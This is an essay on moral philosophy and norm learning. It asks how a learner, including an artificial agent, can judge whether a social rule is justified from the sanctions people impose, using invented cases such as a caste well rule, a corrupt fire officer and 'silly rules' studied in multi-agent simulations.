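Weighing sanctions and testing a rule directly often lead to the same verdict. If a disinterested inspector fines filthy kitchens, his fines are good evidence for the rule against them. The rule also fits most people's other moral beliefs, and nobody could reasonably reject it. The methods disagree when good people enforce a bad rule, bad people enforce a good one, or nobody enforces anything. The table applies three methods to invented cases of this kind.

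| Case | Discounting for the enforcer's self-interest | Reflective equilibrium | Scanlon's contractualist test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers sincerely keep one caste away from the main well, at a cost to themselves | Strong evidence for the rule | Depends on what else the person believes | Fails |
| A corrupt fire officer fines nightclubs that lock their emergency exits | No evidence either way | Passes | Passes |
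| A group punishes breaches of an arbitrary rule, which helps to keep its other rules working | Little evidence either way | Passes only with a theory of what the rule does for the group | Passes if the burden is light and fairly shared |
| Nobody has ever poisoned the well, so nobody has ever punished it | No sanctions to weigh | Passes | Passes |
| Farm owners cheat powerless labourers of their wages, and nobody punishes them | Can look like evidence against the rule | Passes for most people | Passes |

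### A caste rule that people enforce at their own expense

In the first case, villagers forbid the lowest caste to draw water from the main well. When a potter shares well water with a family of that caste, the other villagers stop buying his pots and walk to the next village for worse ones. Nobody collects a fine, and everyone is sincere.

People do make sacrifices of this size for caste. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2023) offered labourers in rural India jobs associated with particular castes. According to Oh's working paper, labourers were 23 percentage points less likely to accept work linked to another caste, and 47 points less likely if that caste ranked below their own. It made no difference whether others would learn of their choice. In a further experiment, 43% refused to spend ten minutes on another caste's task for ten times their daily wage. Although these labourers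 were limiting their own conduct rather than punishing anyone, a private sacrifice is a good sign of conviction.

A learner who checks the villagers for self-interest will therefore find little reason to discount their boycott of the potter. With the earlier figures for a disinterested inspector, the boycott has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that the well rule is justified from 50% to 89%.

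The learner may have looked for the wrong kind of gain, since a villager who pays more for worse pots may be gaining status. The jurist and anti-caste campaigner B. R. Ambedkar wrote in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) that each caste takes "its pride and its consolation" in ranking above some other caste. He thought this was why the castes could not unite against the system, since many of them had rank to lose.

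But Ambedkar did not think people kept caste rules out of cynicism. In a passage reproduced in The Wire's *On Ambedkar Jayanti Remembering the Annihilation of Caste*, he writes that Hindus observe caste because they are deeply religious, and that the fault lies in what their religion has taught them. If the villagers all learned the rule from the same teachers, they would have boycotted the potter whether or not the rule was justified. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the learner's credence returns to 50%.

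This holds even though the boycotters sacrifice something to take part. Henrich and Boyd (2001) asked why people punish others at a loss to themselves when they could leave the job to someone else, and argued that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain such punishment. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) infer from this that group enforcement can stabilize almost any arbitrary rule.

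So a careful learner can remove the false evidence, but that only restores the view she held before she saw it. She needs a moral standard to conclude that the well rule is *wrong*.

Reflective equilibrium gives different people different answers. Most outsiders are sure that birth can't make anyone's touch unclean and would give up the rule at once, but a villager may hold no belief that conflicts with it. Ambedkar describes a further obstacle in the Hindu law texts he cites, which require people to follow scripture or ancient custom. When two texts conflict, fixed rules decide between them, and nobody asks which agrees with reason. People who broke caste rules on railway journeys might have wondered why they kept them at home, but the texts prescribed a penance instead, so the inconsistency never led them to revise the rules.

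Ambedkar was arguing for a cause, and some reformers replied that the texts, properly read, did not support caste. He answered that what mattered was how people understood them. Either way, a villager must treat some religious belief as open to question before she can start revising.

Scanlon's test gives a firmer answer, which is that the family can reasonably reject the rule. Under the rule, the lowest caste has to drink worse water and live with a daily insult. If the well were open to all, the other villagers would lose some rank and feel some disgust. They may also believe that sharing water would pollute them, but that objection is only as strong as the harm they would suffer, and no ordinary evidence shows that pollution would harm them.

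Gaus's version is less reliable here because it judges a rule by each person's own values. If the lowest caste had sincerely absorbed the same religion, and better information would not change their minds, everyone might have sufficient reason to endorse the rule, in which case it would pass.

### A sound rule with a corrupt enforcer

The fire officer in the second case pockets the fines he collects from nightclubs. Like the self-interested food inspector, he would fine a club whether or not the rule against locked exits was justified, so a learner who was 50% confident that the rule was justified before seeing a fine stays at 50%.

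This answers a narrow question correctly, but the rule may still be sound, as with the Massachusetts speeding tickets. A learner who accepted a rule only after a trustworthy person had enforced it would miss that.

Both of the other methods settle the matter without considering the officer. Hardly anyone holds a moral belief more firmly than that people should not burn to death behind a locked door. Under Scanlon's test, a guest who could die has a far stronger objection to locked exits than the owner has to unlocked ones. The owner wants to stop people slipping in without paying, but could fit an alarm to the door instead. The owner has a good objection to an officer who keeps the money, but that is a reason to replace the officer.

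### Silly rules

The third case has its own research literature. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule *important* if one person's compliance directly gives someone else a material benefit, as with a speed limit, and *silly* if it does not, as with a dress code. People who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

The main example comes from ethnographic work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

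To explain why groups keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which group members meet in random pairs. At each meeting, one member is a potential victim, the other is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are *punishers*, who always punish when they are bystanders and lose a small amount at each meeting to signal this. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything.

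Apart from the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true proportion, so members estimate it from what they see. A member whose beliefs amount to having seen α punishers and β non-punishers estimates the proportion as α/(α + β). Members can leave at any time and receive a payoff of zero.

Silly rules let members observe whether others punish violations while nothing is at stake. A member whose estimate rests on the equivalent of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers puts the proportion of punishers at 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. If a rumour shakes the member's confidence, so that the same 60% rests on the equivalent of just 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, one more non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, and leaving starts to look sensible. In the model, silly rules add meetings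 without replacing important ones. If nine meetings in ten involve a silly rule, the member sees about ten bystanders for each important meeting and can correct a misleading start before losing much.

The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents at each setting. When members already had a firm and accurate idea of the proportion of punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often. When members had lost confidence in enforcement without good reason, silly rules helped if they placed little burden on members. About 75% of groups in which 90% of meetings involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average, whereas groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the proportion of punishers had really fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner,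 which left their members better off than staying would have.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports another benefit, practice. Eight agents at a time learned by trial and error to gather berries worth four points each. Pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, each berry it gathered was worth only one point. Agents could also hit one another with a beam, in which case the user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In two of the three versions of the game, the other agents saw an agent change colour when it ate a taboo berry, and hitting a marked agent earned 15 points.

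In an experiment by Köster and colleagues, agents without a taboo never learned to avoid poisonous pink berries, because the harm came too long after they ate them. Agents with a taboo on those berries did learn. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to avoid the poison faster. The group also earned more in the middle stages of training, though there was no significant difference early or late. The second taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, a skill that works for any rule. Once they punished well, they could also learn more quickly which berries to avoid.

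Current language models have trouble even identifying a silly rule. Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer into a debate about hard exam questions with two other agents, who enforced one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others refused to share their reasoning. The other agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the norm. The researchers then made the quirks burdensome to copy, for example by having an agent open with a sonnet when the newcomer was limited to 200 words. Children copy pointless actions less when copying is burdensome, but the models kept copying. The strongest model's performance fell by more than half on both the questions and the norm.

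### Does usefulness justify a silly rule?

In both simulations, the benefit comes from enforcing the rule and does not depend on its content. A group could have got the same benefit from a taboo on a different harmless berry. Sanctions are therefore poor evidence that this particular rule has any merit, because the group would have punished breaches of almost any other rule in its place. They do show that the group still maintains the practice, which may be useful. As with driving on the left, enforcement here helps create the reason for following the rule.

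A rule's usefulness also has to outweigh its burdens, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define silly rules only by what compliance does for *other* people. A rule that makes one group leave every café by the side door gives nobody else a material benefit, so it counts as silly however much that group suffers from it. If a dress code for everyone would provide the same practice, people in that group can reasonably reject the side-door rule. The dress code would probably pass if it took everyone a minute a day. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices could then give a newcomer reason to follow it.

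In reflective equilibrium, someone who wants to keep a silly rule needs a background theory about what the rule does, and that theory needs support independent of the rule. The simulations offer a little support, but in the first, punishers never fail to punish, and in the second, agents earn points for punishing exactly those the designers marked. Neither simulation shows that the Awá's arrows hold the Awá together, or that a group could not get the same benefit in a less burdensome way.

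### Justified rules that nobody punishes

When everyone follows a rule, there are no penalties to learn from. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, outsiders comply whenever the bystander would punish them, so the bystander never has to. The village with the well has no record of punishing poisoners because nobody has poisoned it. A learner can watch what people avoid, as Cranefield's route-watching agents did, but few people want to poison a well anyway, so avoidance alone doesn't show that a rule forbids it. The other two methods can support the rule without a record of punishment, because it fits nearly everyone's moral beliefs and nobody has a reasonable objection to leaving the well unpoisoned.

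The farm owners are a harder case because they do break the rule. They promise day labourers a wage and often refuse to pay it. The labourers can't afford a lawyer, and anyone who complains gets no work the following week.

An unpunished violation is weaker evidence against a rule when the victims have little power to punish it. Suppose that where victims can fight back, 20% of violations go unpunished if the rule is justified and 90% if it isn't. One unpunished violation then lowers the probability that the rule is justified from 50% to 18%. If the victims are powerless, the figures might be 95% and 99%, and the same observation lowers the probability only to 49%. A learner who applied the first pair of figures to the farm would soon be sure that the rule against cheating labourers was unjustified.

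In *Caste and Punishment*, Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr (2009) found a gap of this kind in an experiment. Low-caste participants were much less willing than others to punish violations of a cooperation norm that hurt members of their own caste. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, education and political participation, and they suggest that it reflects a cultural difference in concern for one's own community. If wrongs against some people go unpunished more often, whether because of fear or this cultural difference, a learner should infer less from the lack of punishment when those people are the victims.

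Under Scanlon's test, the labourer's objection to going without food easily outweighs the owner's objection to paying what he promised. Most people would reach the same view in reflective equilibrium, because an owner who expects merchants to pay for his grain already accepts that people should pay what they owe. He could avoid the conclusion only by holding that labourers don't matter morally.

### Are the sanctions redundant?

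These cases suggest using inference to estimate how far a learner can trust a sanction as a sign of harms, burdens or other people's judgments, and using the moral tests as the standard for which harms and burdens would justify a rule.

One objection is that the sanctions are then redundant, because a learner who can apply Scanlon's test could look at the harms directly and ignore the fines.

A learner could apply her moral standard directly if she knew the harms. Suppose a village bans a mushroom that she thinks has a 30% chance of being poisonous. She has already decided that the ban is justified if the mushroom is poisonous and unjustified if it is harmless, because people need the food. She then sees an elder with nothing to gain scold a child for picking one. With a likelihood ratio of 8, this raises the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, and therefore that the ban is justified,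 to 77%. If the scolding came from a trader who sells a rival mushroom, the ratio might be 1.1, and the probability would rise only to 32%. Her moral standard is the same in both cases, but she needs an estimate of the danger to apply it.

If a laboratory then tests the mushroom, the objection succeeds, because once the learner knows whether it is poisonous, the elder's scolding adds nothing. Sanctions are useful only while the learner lacks a better source.

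A learner may go a long time without finding out for herself which acts are harmful, as Köster and colleagues' agents did when they had no taboo to guide them. With one taboo, punishment reliably indicated the poisonous berry because the designers had made that berry taboo. When they added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, a berry that agents were punished for eating had an even chance of being harmless.

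In the same game, every punisher earned points for punishing, so a learner that discarded all sanctions from rewarded enforcers would have lost the only useful signal. Those sanctions were informative because the agents earned points only for punishing taboo-breakers, whereas the corrupt fire officer profits from any fine he can impose.

People's resistance to sanctions can also reveal burdens the learner had not considered. For example, a family may keep returning to a forbidden well even though their neighbours punish them every time.

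One weakness in the division of labour is that the moral standards may themselves come from enforcement. Leibo and colleagues argue that being rational means meeting whatever standards of justification a community holds and enforces, and that these standards vary between cultures as manners do. The rules Ambedkar describes for settling conflicts between sacred texts would be one example, and Scanlon's test might be another. If this is right, a learner who tests her village's norms against such standards has only replaced one set of local norms with another.

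This would explain where her standard came from without showing that it is mistaken. A person can learn arithmetic from a teacher who punishes wrong answers and still use it to catch the teacher in an error. But the point counts against presenting a moral test as neutral. The learner should be more confident in a verdict that several standards support, such as the one about fire exits, than in one that depends on a standard she has never questioned.

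### Predicting, complying, enforcing and endorsing

A learner who remains unsure about a rule still has to act. She can *predict* that people will punish breaches, *comply* with the rule, *enforce* it on others, or *endorse* it as justified. She can do any of these without doing all of them.

Researchers make similar distinctions. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a commentary on work by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, discusses how she separates compliance, enforcement and commentary. It also contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with the stronger "Your behavior is inappropriate", which makes a general claim. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that people can follow a social norm for purely instrumental reasons, such as fear of punishment, without endorsing it.

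Benchmarks for AI agents cover only part of this. Li and colleagues introduce NormGym with the example of a new care home employee whose coworkers expect them to follow and enforce the local rules, but the benchmark has no tasks that require the employee to enforce them.

A person can predict a sanction without deciding whether the rule is justified. For example, they can be 95% sure that the corrupt fire officer will fine a club without thinking any better of him.

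The decisions to comply with a rule and to enforce it both depend on whether the rule is justified, but they can require very different levels of confidence. Suppose a visitor sees a guard tell someone off for sitting on the steps of a shrine. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule is justified. The figures below are invented and include the downsides for other people.

| What she could do | Cost if the rule is justified | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at 50% |
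|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the steps | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sit on the steps | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Report someone who sits there | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Say nothing | 10 | 0 | 5 |

At 50%, she should keep off the steps herself and say nothing about anyone else. In general, an action is worth taking if the probability that the rule is justified exceeds:

cost of acting if the rule is unjustified / (cost of acting if the rule is unjustified + cost of not acting if the rule is justified)

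The confidence threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, for keeping off the steps and 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, for reporting someone. Complying needs less confidence because a mistake means only a short walk to a bench for the visitor, whereas a mistaken report gets an innocent person into trouble. The chance of a fine would lower the threshold for complying further.

The order can reverse when compliance hurts someone else. The caste rule requires a villager to refuse water to a thirsty family. If refusing does 20 units of harm when the rule is unjustified, and giving them water does 5 when it is justified, she should be at least 80% sure the rule is justified before she complies. That is more confidence than the visitor needs to report a stranger.

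Even someone who is sure of a rule may not know who is entitled to enforce it, or how harshly. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term *metanorms* for the informal rules that govern this. Metanorms vary considerably between societies, and the study explores whether people learn them by watching others punish. A visitor who shouts at the person on the steps may be right that the person is breaking a rule, but the shouting may itself break a local metanorm.

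A designer of software agents also has to consider how many agents will behave the same way. One visitor who follows an outdated rule does little harm, but *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots which are slow to notice a change in norms may keep obsolete ones in force. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that if many self-driving cars ignored silly rules, human drivers might lose an easy way to tell whether others would still enforce the important ones. The same researchers point out that an agent which treats every enforced rule as equally important will compromise on all of them equally when it cannot follow them all, although it would do better to keep to the speed limit and break the dress code.

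People who endorse a rule should be honest about how sure they are. If the visitor tells friends that the rule about the steps is right, they may count her opinion as independent support, although she has only the guard's word for it. She can avoid misleading them by saying that the guard enforces the rule and that she doesn't know why. A nightclub guest who has thought about fires can say without reservation that the rule about exits is a good one. He can also keep the exits clear himself and report a locked one to somebody other than the corrupt officer, while still expecting that officer to fine the club.
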